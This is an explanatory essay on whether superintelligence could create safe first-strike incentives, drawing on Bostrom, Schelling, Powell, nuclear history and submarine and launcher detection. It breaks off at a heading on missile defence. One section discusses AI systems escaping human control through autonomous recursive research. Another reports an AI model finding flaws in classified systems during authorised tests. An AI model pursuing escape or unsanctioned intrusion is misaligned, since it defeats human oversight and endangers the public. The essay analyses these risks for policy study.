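# First-Strike Incentives from Advanced AI: National Projects, Deterrence and Global Governance

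## What is a safe first strike, and why does AI raise the question?

A first strike is an attack that aims to cripple an enemy's forces before the enemy can use them. It counts as safe if the attacker expects to escape serious retaliation. The idea comes from nuclear strategy, where the main protection against a first strike has been each side's ability to hit back afterward. Superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might remove that protection. A state or firm that had it first could perhaps disarm its rivals at little risk, and rivals who saw this coming would have a reason to attack before that happened.

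The argument still rests largely on theory and analogy with the atomic bomb. Much of its vocabulary comes from a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has drawn many white balls (beneficial technologies) and some grey ones (mixed or moderately harmful). It has not yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than wise policy.

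His hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. Stated more exactly: if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless it has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That is his name for the present world order, which he describes by three features:

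- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop every individual or small group on their territory from doing something highly illegal.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. No dependable mechanism makes states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives are diverse. Many actors pursue money, power or status, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

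The "unless" clause matters, because it leaves open that a better-governed world could hold the same technology and survive it.

Bostrom also sets a threshold for "devastation", which is any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts over a decade. Losing 15 per cent of the population would mean roughly 1.2 billion deaths today and, as a share of population, is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression cut world output by no more than about 15 per cent, and the world economy regained most of that loss before the decade ended. Bostrom set the threshold below human extinction because he wanted to know when the harm would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic preventive measures. He considers the hypothesis an open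 question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

Two types of black ball matter most for AI. In a Type-1 vulnerability, mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious individuals or small groups can cause it, as would happen if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors, usually states, may be the only ones with the means of destruction, but ordinary motives such as self-protection give them a reason to use it.

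Under Bostrom's definition of Type-2a, powerful actors can produce civilization-devastating harms and, in the semi-anarchic default condition, face incentives to do so. Nuclear-armed states have had this capability for decades. Whether they also have the incentive depends on what they expect to happen to them afterwards. The same distinction between capability and incentive appears in the debate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of commissioned papers from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether AGI would alter the nuclear balance or would mainly give more actors destructive capabilities.

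### Second-strike capability

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate devastatingly after suffering an attack. When two rivals both have it, each can destroy the other even if the other strikes first. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction, or MAD.

The superpowers did not both have reasonably secure retaliatory forces until the mid-1960s. Before then, Bostrom recounts, American war plans leaned much further towards a preemptive strike on the Soviet nuclear arsenal in any crisis. Missile submarines did the most to change this, because strategists thought it practically impossible for an attacker to destroy the whole fleet in one strike. Keeping bombers on continuous airborne alert was another option, but it was expensive and raised the risk of an accidental or unauthorized attack. Hardened silos can guarantee retaliation if a country builds enough of them, but so many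 missiles would also threaten the other side with a first strike. Road-mobile launchers are harder to hit, but the Soviet Union did not deploy them until 1985.

Bostrom then imagines a world in which missile submarines are easy to track and nuclear weapons are more fragile, so that one detonation destroys other warheads over a much wider radius. Launches are also very hard to detect, which rules out firing back while the enemy's missiles are still in the air. Under these conditions, it might have been impossible for either superpower to protect its ability to retaliate. Whichever side struck first would have survived relatively unscathed while the other was utterly destroyed, and mutual fear could easily have set off a rush to all-out war. The prospect of gain could add to the motive for war, since a technology that made land or raw materials much more valuable would make conquest profitable,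 which it mostly isn't now.

A small piece of algebra shows how strongly the incentive depends on retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper, sets out the nuclear case for comparison with AI. Let *p* be the probability that a first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the destruction that the attacker suffers if it fails, and *I* the cost of making the attempt. If holding back costs nothing, striking pays only when victory is worth more than

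T = (I + (1 − p)D) / p

If, purely for illustration, *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, a 10 per cent chance of disarming the enemy means victory would have to be worth 910, about nine times the destruction. The threshold falls to 102 at 50 per cent, about 12 at 90 per cent and about 2 at 99 per cent. Secure submarines keep *p* close to zero, which makes the threshold too high to meet. Bostrom's counterfactual pushes *p* towards one. It also undermines the assumption that a state loses nothing by holding back, because its rival faces the same calculation.

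The *p* that matters is the attacker's own estimate. Cold War planners largely ignored the possibility of nuclear winter, so they could have judged a strike survivable when it was not. Confidence that submarines would survive a first strike may also have been misplaced. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet as saying that the US could at one time identify Soviet submarines by hull number and threaten the missile-carrying ones at very short notice.

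### Three acts that go by one name

In the debate about AI, "striking first" can mean any of three acts, which have different targets and victims. Distinguishing them helps because we can learn little about one from evidence about the others.

#### Attacking rivals with an advantage that AI supplied

This act is closest to the original nuclear case. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal by an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and a technology entrepreneur, lists inventions that could make it possible. They include a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, the ability to pinpoint every mobile launcher, and a missile defence that stops whatever the victim fires. The transparent ocean is the same idea as Bostrom's trackable submarines.

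*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes two degrees of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrent stays intact, for instance with a cyberweapon that wrecks infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would upend the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the mercy of one state. Only a strategic monopoly would make an all-out attack on a nuclear power safe. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of racing to superintelligence, likewise holds that a decisive military advantage requires that a nuclear power can no longer credibly threaten to retaliate.

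Whether AI could achieve this is disputed. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could thwart such weapons and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report his doubts in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) and reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to strike in a crisis. This follows from the algebra above, because a mistaken estimate of *p* moves the threshold as much as a correct one.

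#### Attacking a rival's AI project before it succeeds

A strike on an AI project would target a data centre or a training run, using anything from a covert cyberattack to missiles. The motive would usually differ too, because most such attacks would be preventive, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later even though it poses no immediate threat. A preemptive attack, by contrast, responds to an enemy who seems about to strike, as in Bostrom's dash to war.

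Leaders considered such attacks early in the nuclear age. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) used three scenarios to assess the likelihood of a preventive war over AGI. They judged it low in absolute terms but found, more surprisingly, that war looked relatively more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. The greater risk of attack may therefore come from the state leading the race rather than the one falling behind.

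An attack on a data centre fits the phrase "safe first strike" badly. A nuclear power that loses a data centre still has its missiles, so the attacker is safe only if the victim chooses not to retaliate. The loss of a data centre could devastate civilization only by leading to war.

#### Starting a dangerous development run

In the last act, a developer starts or launches an AI system that might escape human control. This puts everyone at risk, though it isn't an attack on anyone. One route to losing control is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. Bostrom uses a thought experiment he calls "Castle Bravissimo" to explain why he groups this act with a nuclear strike.

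The hypothetical Castle Bravissimo combines two real events. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the surrounding air or water. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not, and the first nuclear test in 1945 confirmed them. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons, and 8 at most, because they assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would react. Both did, and the yield was 15 megatons. In Castle Bravissimo, the atmosphere can ignite, scientists overlook this as easily as they overlooked the lithium reaction, and life on Earth ends in 1945.

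So far this is an accident, which Bostrom puts in a separate category, Type-0. He then supposes that careful calculation had shown a 1 per cent chance of ignition, and that settling the question would take ten more years of study. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would presumably have wanted humanity to wait, but they would also have feared that Germany had an advanced bomb project and that Hitler might not stop for a 1 per cent risk. They might have concluded that testing was less dangerous than waiting.

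In this version, nobody wants a catastrophe, but each rival has an incentive to risk one. Bostrom therefore counts the case as Type-2a, with a harm that is probabilistic instead of certain. To distinguish it from an accident, he asks what the same people would have done if they could have coordinated. The disaster is Type-0 if they would have gone ahead anyway, mistakenly believing that the benefits outweighed the costs, and Type-2a if they would have waited, because then the rivalry is to blame.

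This classification has a gap, because his general hypothesis concerns devastation that is "extremely likely", and a gamble with a 1 per cent risk meets that description only if it is repeated many times. If each gamble carried an independent 1 per cent risk, the chance of disaster would pass one half after 69 gambles; at 10 per cent, it would pass one half after seven. Hendrycks and colleagues think that officials who dread losing to a rival might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control, and they compare several powers doing so to a global game of Russian roulette.

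They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who told Oppenheimer that the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere was three in a million. Bostrom's hypothetical 1 per cent is more than 3,000 times higher. Hendrycks and colleagues place the episode after the defeat of Nazi Germany, but it belongs to 1942, when, by Bostrom's account, Teller raised the worry and Oppenheimer took it to his superior. Compton's standard is a stronger precedent because people still feared a German bomb at the time, and it counts somewhat against Bostrom's guess that the project's leaders might have accepted a 1 per cent risk.

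Bostrom makes the connection to AI in an endnote, where he writes that a leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and giving up the lead to a competitor who will take greater risks. He cites a simple model of such a race from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016). *Racing to the precipice* finds that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger. It also reports the surprising result that the risk rises as the teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own.

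*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a bleaker account. Waiting helps keep the peace in a nuclear standoff, but in the paper's model of an AGI race, it does nothing to lower the chance of global catastrophe. Nor does the threat of a second strike deter the leader, because the first developer to build an AGI that obeys it dominates everyone else completely. The conclusion depends on assuming both this total dominance and that the rival will go ahead regardless. The second assumption is needed because two developers who both waited would both be safe.

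### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom lists artificial intelligence as a possible source of a "safe first strike" technology, alongside biological weapons, atomically precise manufacturing and swarms of killer drones. His paper defines the danger but does not show that AI would bring it about. Apart from the endnote on racing, he adds only one on the nuclear balance, where he counts AI among several advances that threaten to undermine deterrence, especially for states with small and unsophisticated arsenals.

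There are three competing responses. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the US race to acquire AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which each power expects its rivals to sabotage any AI project that aims at dominance. Bostrom proposes global governance strong enough to keep states from using such a technology destructively even when they have strong incentives to do so.

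## Why would a state attack when it would rather have peace?

A state can have a reason to strike first even if it does not want conquest. Two peaceful rivals can end up in a preemptive war if each fears that the other is about to attack. If one is gaining strength and cannot convincingly promise restraint later, the other may start a preventive war. Theorists developed both explanations with conventional and nuclear weapons in mind, and the historical record gives some idea of how often leaders have attacked for these reasons.

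### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) explains how a surprise attack could start a war that neither side wanted, using the example of an armed householder who investigates a noise at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

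To see when such fear justifies a strike, suppose that each of two states must either wait or strike. Each state faces four possible outcomes, and a letter stands for the value it places on each:

- *W*: both sides wait.
- *F*: it strikes while its rival waits.
- *S*: its rival strikes while it waits.
- *M*: both sides strike.

Let *p* now stand for the chance, as the state sees it, that its rival will strike. On average, waiting is worth (1 − p)W + pS and striking is worth (1 − p)F + pM. Provided that the state prefers peace to a successful surprise attack (W > F) and would rather strike too than absorb the blow (M > S), it should wait as long as

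p < (W − F) / ((W − F) + (M − S))

W − F is what a state loses by attacking a rival who would have kept the peace, and M − S is what it loses by failing to attack one who attacks. Schelling gives an equivalent formula in a footnote. The RAND economist Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called the threshold the "critical risk".

In a purely illustrative example, peace is worth 100 to a state, a joint strike 20 and absorbing a surprise attack 0. If a successful surprise attack is worth 60, the threshold is 0.67, so the state should wait unless it puts the chance of an attack above two in three. If a successful surprise attack is worth 95, the threshold drops to 0.20, even though the state still prefers peace. If it is worth more than 100, striking is the better choice even when the rival is certain to stay peaceful.

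Because *F* is lower when the victim can retaliate, weapons that would not survive an attack do little to deter one. Ellsberg gave the example of American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The Soviet Union could have destroyed them in a surprise attack, so they would hardly have reduced its gain from striking first, but they would have been formidable in an American first strike. They would therefore have made waiting more dangerous for the Soviet Union (a lower *S*) and striking more attractive to the United States (a higher *F*), which lowers the critical risk on both sides. Submarines have the opposite effect. If striking does a state no good even when an attack is certain (M = S), the critical risk is 1 and the state should always wait.

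Schelling found that mutual fear does not gradually turn a small risk of attack into a large one when two players calculate and understand each other's position. He gave each side a known chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake and worked out whether mutual fear would increase it. As long as both chances stay below the threshold, each side can see that the other has no reason to strike in self-defence, so both choose to wait. If either chance rises even slightly above the threshold, both attack for certain. With a surprise attack worth 95, a 19 per cent chance of a mistaken strike by the rival would create no danger beyond that strike, but a 21 per cent chance would lead both sides to attack.

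A gradual spiral does appear once people act from nervousness or depend on imperfect warning systems. A warning system can miss a real attack or mistake seagulls for bombers, and on a given budget, making one error rarer makes the other more common. A frightened state will tolerate more false alarms, which makes it more dangerous to its rival, which may then do the same. If the two sides are alike and peace is worth more than a successful surprise attack, Schelling's model implies that they would do best to agree to have no warning systems. An agreement on how sensitive the systems should be is hard to enforce because neither side can observe how much evidence the other requires before launching. Schelling therefore looked to measures that both sides can see, such as forces unsuited to surprise attack, or help from the richer side in making the other's warning system more reliable.

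### The commitment problem

Reciprocal fear requires two sides that could strike now, but a rising power can provoke an attack while it is still weak because of what it may do later.

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon tried to explain why states fail to reach one. Part of his answer is that each side has private information about its strength and a reason to misrepresent it. Before the war between Japan and Russia in 1904, Japan's leaders knew their forces were better than the Russians thought. The Russians would have dismissed a mere claim to that effect, and proving it would have meant revealing how Japan planned to win.

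His other explanation is the commitment problem. A deal would suit both sides, but at least one would have an incentive to break it, and no authority exists to enforce it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, applies both explanations to superintelligence and puts more weight on the commitment problem.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, reduces Fearon's account of preventive war to a short condition. Two states share something valuable, such as territory, over a long period. Either can fight instead, in which case the winner takes everything except a fraction *d* that the war destroys. The rising state's chance of winning will soon increase by Δ. If the states care enough about the future, the declining one attacks when

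Δ(1 − d) > d

In words, it attacks when it would gain more by fighting now rather than later than the war would destroy.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the declining state has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war today but will have only a 40 per cent chance after the shift, and that war destroys a fifth of the prize. Fighting now is worth 0.56 of the prize to the declining state (0.7 × 0.8). After the shift, the rising state could get 0.48 by fighting (0.6 × 0.8), so it will accept no less than that in a settlement. The declining state would then keep at most 0.52, which is less than it expects from fighting now, so it attacks. Both states would do better if the rising state could commit to taking only 0.40. The declining state would keep 0.60, and the rising state would get more than the 0.24 it can expect from a war today (0.3 × 0.8). But nothing would stop the rising state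 from demanding 0.48 once it is strong.

Only a large shift has this effect, because the advantage of fighting early must outweigh the destruction. When war destroys a fifth of the prize, Δ must exceed 25 percentage points. Speed matters because the rising state can secure peace only through concessions it makes before the shift. In the example, it could do so by letting its rival hold the whole prize until then, if that period made up more than about 8 per cent of the value the rival places on the entire future. A shift over decades might leave time for that, but one over weeks almost certainly would not. The declining state must also foresee the shift, since afterwards it can no longer fight on good terms. Because it acts on a forecast, a mistaken one can also start a war.

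Powell found the same pattern in civil wars, revolutions and other costly conflicts in *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004). The paper also covers first-strike advantages. Suppose attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by *f*, being attacked first lowers it by *f*, and fighting destroys a fraction *d* of what is in dispute. Sufficiently patient states then cannot sustain a settlement when 2f(1 − d) > d. Negotiating gives a rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power.

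Better information does not solve a commitment problem and can make war more likely. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain that no concession it could accept would satisfy Hitler. A concession may also make the problem worse if the thing conceded is a source of power, as the Golan Heights were in 1967. Advanced AI chips might be another example, since a state that gave them up to settle one dispute could be weaker in the next.

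### Bertrand Russell and the American atomic monopoly

The years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs, come close to the situation in Powell's model. Americans could foresee that the Soviet Union would build a bomb, and the shift in power looked likely to be large. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should use its advantage while it lasted. In an Amsterdam lecture reported by the news agency NZPA in October 1947, he warned that a war fought after the Soviet Union had stockpiled bombs would be the end of western Europe "except as a site for a few military outposts".

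Hendrycks and colleagues oversimplify when they write that Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes. According to Perkins (1994), Russell called for war only if the Soviets refused international controls. David Blitz's *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* describes this as a threat that Russell intended to prevent war. In a reply to Blitz, Perkins says he doesn't mind whether people call it a form of preventive war, as long as they understand the condition. Russell himself added to the confusion in 1959, when a BBC interviewer asked whether he had advocated preventive war against Soviet Russia. According to The Spectator (1996), he answered, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it."

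Russell was in effect trying to solve the commitment problem. He wanted to use the temporary American advantage to obtain international control of atomic energy, or even a world government, which would have protected both sides once the advantage was gone. But his plan relied on a threat to make the Soviet Union agree, and Schelling explains that compelling an enemy to act is harder than deterring him, because whoever makes the threat must also take the step that starts the conflict. The United States did not start a war, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

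Preventive war still tempted American leaders after the United States lost its nuclear monopoly. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the cost of staying ready to retaliate instantly for an indefinite period. If that cost threatened to push the country into war or dictatorship, he wrote, the government would have to consider whether it had a duty to future generations to start a war at the best moment it could choose. Powell reads the letter as evidence of a separate motive for preventive war, because Eisenhower apparently believed deterrence would work but feared the country could not afford it forever.

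### The United States and China's bomb, 1960–64

The United States faced a similar choice when China began to develop nuclear weapons. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, reconstructed the American debate from declassified documents. President Kennedy and his senior advisers considered both bombing China's nuclear facilities and sending covert paramilitary forces against them (National Security Archive, 2001). Kennedy's aides and CIA officials also discussed preventive action with senior officials from Taiwan. Some historians believe Kennedy wanted his envoy Averell Harriman to explore joint action with Moscow, including force if necessary, while others doubt that he had anything specific in mind.

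State Department analysts challenged the view that a Chinese bomb would greatly change the balance of power. They concluded that the bomb need not impose new military limits on the US response to aggression in Asia. Even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not remove the basic asymmetry between the two countries, and the analysts expected China to keep to border clashes and support for revolutionary movements. They recommended no change in policy. According to the National Security Archive, a department study of October 1963 found that the bomb's direct military value to China lay in deterring attacks on its own territory.

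The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) reports that Secretary of State Dean Rusk received the analysts' work favourably. Their work therefore plausibly influenced the decision, though the title makes the stronger claim that it prevented a nuclear war. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, and the United States did not attack.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes since 1941

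Case histories cannot show whether these episodes were typical, so *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) compiles every case between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear infrastructure of a state without nuclear weapons. It counts only state-sanctioned attacks meant to delay a country's acquisition of the bomb. It then tests statistically whether a state is more likely to attack, or consider attacking, when it feels highly threatened by the prospect of a particular country getting nuclear weapons.

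The results support that explanation. States were more likely to attack, or make serious plans to, if the two states had fought before, if their foreign policy interests diverged, or if the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic. More surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor concern about international condemnation deterred attackers.

In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's code on the original data and got the same estimate for violent conflict, 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. This makes a computational error unlikely but does not test the choice of cases. Because the standard error is large, the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

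Actual attacks were uncommon. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states attacked nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. The best known is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Some took place during wars that were already under way, when the attacker had less peace to lose. Because none of the targeted countries had nuclear weapons, we cannot infer from the finding about retaliation whether a state would dare to attack a nuclear power.

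### Why leaders considered preventive war more often than they chose it

Fear of retaliation partly explains the restraint. In Powell's condition, if war would destroy half of what is at stake, no shift in power can make attacking worthwhile, because the shift, Δ, cannot exceed 1. This fits the later Cold War well but not the earlier cases, because the Soviet Union could not retaliate with atomic bombs before 1949 and China could not before late 1964. War with either would still have been destructive.

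Another reason, judging by the Chinese case, is that the shift in power looked smaller on closer inspection. A few Chinese bombs would not have taken away America's ability to retaliate, so the United States could still rely on deterrence. Preventive strikes also achieve less than the wars in Powell's model, where the winner eliminates its rival for good. A strike on a nuclear facility may only delay the programme, leaving the attacker to face the same decision again with a more hostile opponent.

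Restraint in these cases is still weak evidence that preventive war is improbable. Even if the chance of an attack had been 30 per cent in both the late 1940s and the early 1960s, the chance of no attack in either period would have been 49 per cent.

AI could remove the reasons for restraint if it gave one state a decisive advantage. The analysts who studied China's bomb could assume that American deterrence would still work. A rival facing what Hendrycks and colleagues call a strategic monopoly could not assume that its own deterrent would, and it would have much more to gain from acting early. But the leading AI powers, the United States and China, already have nuclear weapons. As long as they can retaliate, an attack on either could be far more destructive than an attack on China would have been in 1963.

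The same reasoning helps explain why Burdette and Demelash found that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A leading state whose rivals are catching up is the declining state in Powell's model, and it would lose least by fighting while its monopoly lasts. America's atomic monopoly is the nearest precedent, and it ended without an attack. That is mildly reassuring, but the early atomic bomb gave the United States much less power over its rivals than some people expect superintelligence to give its owner.

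A state loses far less by sabotaging a rival's project than by going to war, as long as the victim does not escalate. States have rarely started wars to stop a rival from getting the bomb, but they have bombed nuclear facilities, and the Stuxnet computer worm later damaged Iranian centrifuges. The rarity of preventive war is therefore little reason to expect states to leave each other's AI projects alone.

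Timing may be the largest difference. American officials had several years to study China's programme and reconsider their first fears. If AI systems took over AI research, the balance of power might shift within months, leaving little time for concessions or second thoughts. A shift that nobody foresaw would not cause a preventive war, because rivals would have no chance to start one. The danger is greatest when the change is too fast for bargaining but visible early enough for a rival to attack.

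## Could AI give one state or firm an advantage that is both decisive and safe to use?

An advantage is decisive if its holder can impose its will on every rival. It can be decisive or safe to use without being both. The United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and had no reason to fear devastating retaliation from either, yet it lost both wars. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cited these defeats on the 80,000 Hours podcast to warn against equating technological supremacy with political control. He and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, had just written about AI and nuclear deterrence for *Foreign Affairs*. They think the odds are against any state that tries to disarm a nuclear rival, though a very rapid advance in AI could change those odds.

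### What subnuclear dominance could achieve

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage, strategic monopoly and subnuclear dominance. Subnuclear dominance looks easier to reach because it leaves rivals' nuclear weapons intact. They suggest that cyberweapons, exotic electromagnetic-pulse devices or new generations of drones could provide it. Such an advantage might be both decisive and safe to use against a country with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally.

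An AI advantage over a nuclear power would probably be neither decisive nor safe to use. Winter-Levy points out that the US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and that the US and South Korean economies together are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's. Neither advantage has given the richer side much influence over what the Russian and North Korean governments care about most, such as territory and their own survival. Once both sides have nuclear weapons, he argues, the outcome of a dispute depends less on strength than on which side will run the greater risk of escalation, and the weaker side often has more at stake.

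This record comes mostly from sanctions and conventional pressure, which are much milder than shutting down a country's electricity, water and banks in one day. But a harsher attack would not necessarily be safer. A government that has lost its infrastructure has less to protect, and it may not be able to tell whether a nuclear strike is about to follow.

### Cyberattack and the Mythos reports

Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026 that Mythos, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, had needed only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems". He said his source was General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. The claim was widely repeated and suggested that AI could already break into the most closely guarded networks.

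The claim became stronger as it spread. An opinion article in Persuasion, by the head of a group that campaigns to ban superintelligence, said Rudd had "confirmed" it. IBTimes UK reported in *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* that *The Economist*'s defence editor, who had quoted Warner accurately, complained that the quotation had lost crucial context on social media. The model had taken part in an authorised test, not an outside intrusion.

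The best-sourced account is the most modest. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Associated Press, 2026) cites an unnamed US official who said that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours during tests with US intelligence agencies. The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The tests were part of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic initiative to secure critical software against the damage Mythos might do.

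There is decent evidence that a 2026 model could quickly find flaws in sensitive systems when their owner invited it to look. Crippling a country would require much more. The attacker would have to get in uninvited, turn the flaws into working attacks, and stay hidden in many different networks until it could disable them all at once. It would also have to do enough damage that the victim could not soon restore them. Meanwhile, the victim could use similar models to find and repair the same flaws.

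A cyberattack could also target nuclear command, control and communications, the network that warns leaders of an attack and carries their orders to the forces. The American network has more than 150 separate systems, according to Lalwani. Some countries' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, where they could survive a direct nuclear hit. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten such networks, and also the hardest to assess. The longer an intruder stays in the network, the greater the risk of discovery, and a victim that discovers one may conclude that a nuclear attack has begun. An attacker also can't test its malware on the real network, so it has to rely on a model built from incomplete knowledge of a secret system.

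Even cutting the network might not prevent retaliation. British missile submarines carry a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister may have ordered a nuclear response if the country has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if the leadership appeared to be gone. A cyberattack alone would therefore not make a first strike safe, though it could delay a response while other weapons destroy launchers.

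### Finding submarines

Radar cannot find a submerged submarine because seawater blocks almost all electromagnetic radiation. Navies mostly listen for submarines instead, but only low-frequency sound travels far underwater, and the ocean distorts it and adds background noise. Nuclear-powered submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide with each other (Stefanick, 2025, *Undersea nuclear forces*). The range at which they can be heard appears to be shrinking, despite better sonar and signal processing.

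AI could help find submarines by combining many weak signals. Winter-Levy describes a system that would merge sonar readings, satellite radar images of faint surface wakes, and data from magnetic sensors, which detect how a steel hull disturbs the local magnetic field. Underwater drones could patrol continuously and send their readings to the same system. Software might then detect patterns that human analysts miss.

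But software cannot recover information that the sensors did not collect. Making a detector more sensitive produces more false alarms, the same trade-off that Schelling found in systems that warn of nuclear attack. The defender can make detection less reliable by jamming sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. An attacker that wants to cover the whole ocean must also place sensors in waters where its rival can remove or sabotage them.

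American missile submarines can reach tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean and rely on being hard to find. Russian and Chinese submarines are noisier and have to leave from ports near US allies, so both countries keep them in defended waters close to home, known as bastions, where aircraft, mines and attack submarines make any search dangerous. Stefanick expects new sensors to help the defender of a bastion sooner than a distant attacker, because they are easier to install and maintain near home. The United States also has fewer boats to send into the bastions. Its number of nuclear-powered attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific fell from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022.

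Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, likewise judges a serious threat to them "highly unlikely" in the coming decades. Of the technologies Sanchez examined, including quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics, only AI processing of passive sonar improved detection, and the improvement was gradual.

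Not everyone agrees. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), a study led by Roger Bradbury at the Australian National University, warns in its subtitle that the task of countering detection "may be insuperable". Asia Times reports a more recent forecast that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s.

Stefanick's optimistic forecast assumes that the United States and its allies will improve their sensors at about the same pace as Russia and China. That is sensible for ordinary technological competition, but a large lead in AI would make it false. His forecast is therefore better evidence that submarines will survive gradual progress than that they would survive a rival with superintelligence.

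The Cold War shows that a temporary advantage is possible. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than its own and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But Winter-Levy says the Navy could never track them well enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

### Finding mobile launchers

Trucks that carry nuclear missiles look more vulnerable than submarines because satellites can already photograph the areas where the trucks operate. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) shows how much cheaper this has become. Each of France's early SPOT satellites, launched from 1986, cost $200 million to build and could make out details about 10 metres across. A modern SkySat costs less than $5 million and can make out details half a metre across. Two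 SPOT satellites could photograph a target once a day. The 21 SkySats pass over it six times a day on average, and their operator plans to increase this to as many as 30 passes a day.

American intelligence agencies probably already collect more pictures than their analysts can examine, and AI is well suited to examining them. China displays its launchers in parades, so an attacker has plenty of images for training a system to recognise them. Even an approximate location would help, because in most public models of such an attack, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, and a smaller area requires fewer warheads.

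The defender can cheaply widen the area again by driving the trucks faster, covering roads with netting or building decoys that look and move like launchers. In a crisis, it could attack satellites to create gaps in coverage. Lalwani cites the RAND scholar Edward Geist, who argues that AI could also make deception more effective, offsetting the gains in surveillance. Geist has suggested that some of the attacker's problems may be impossible to compute even for extremely advanced AI, though Winter-Levy is reluctant to go that far.

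The technology can also protect a country's ability to retaliate. Fetter and Sankaran expect large groups of small satellites to replace the few expensive ones that now provide early warning and military communications. Hundreds of satellites would be much harder to destroy than a handful.

### Missile defence

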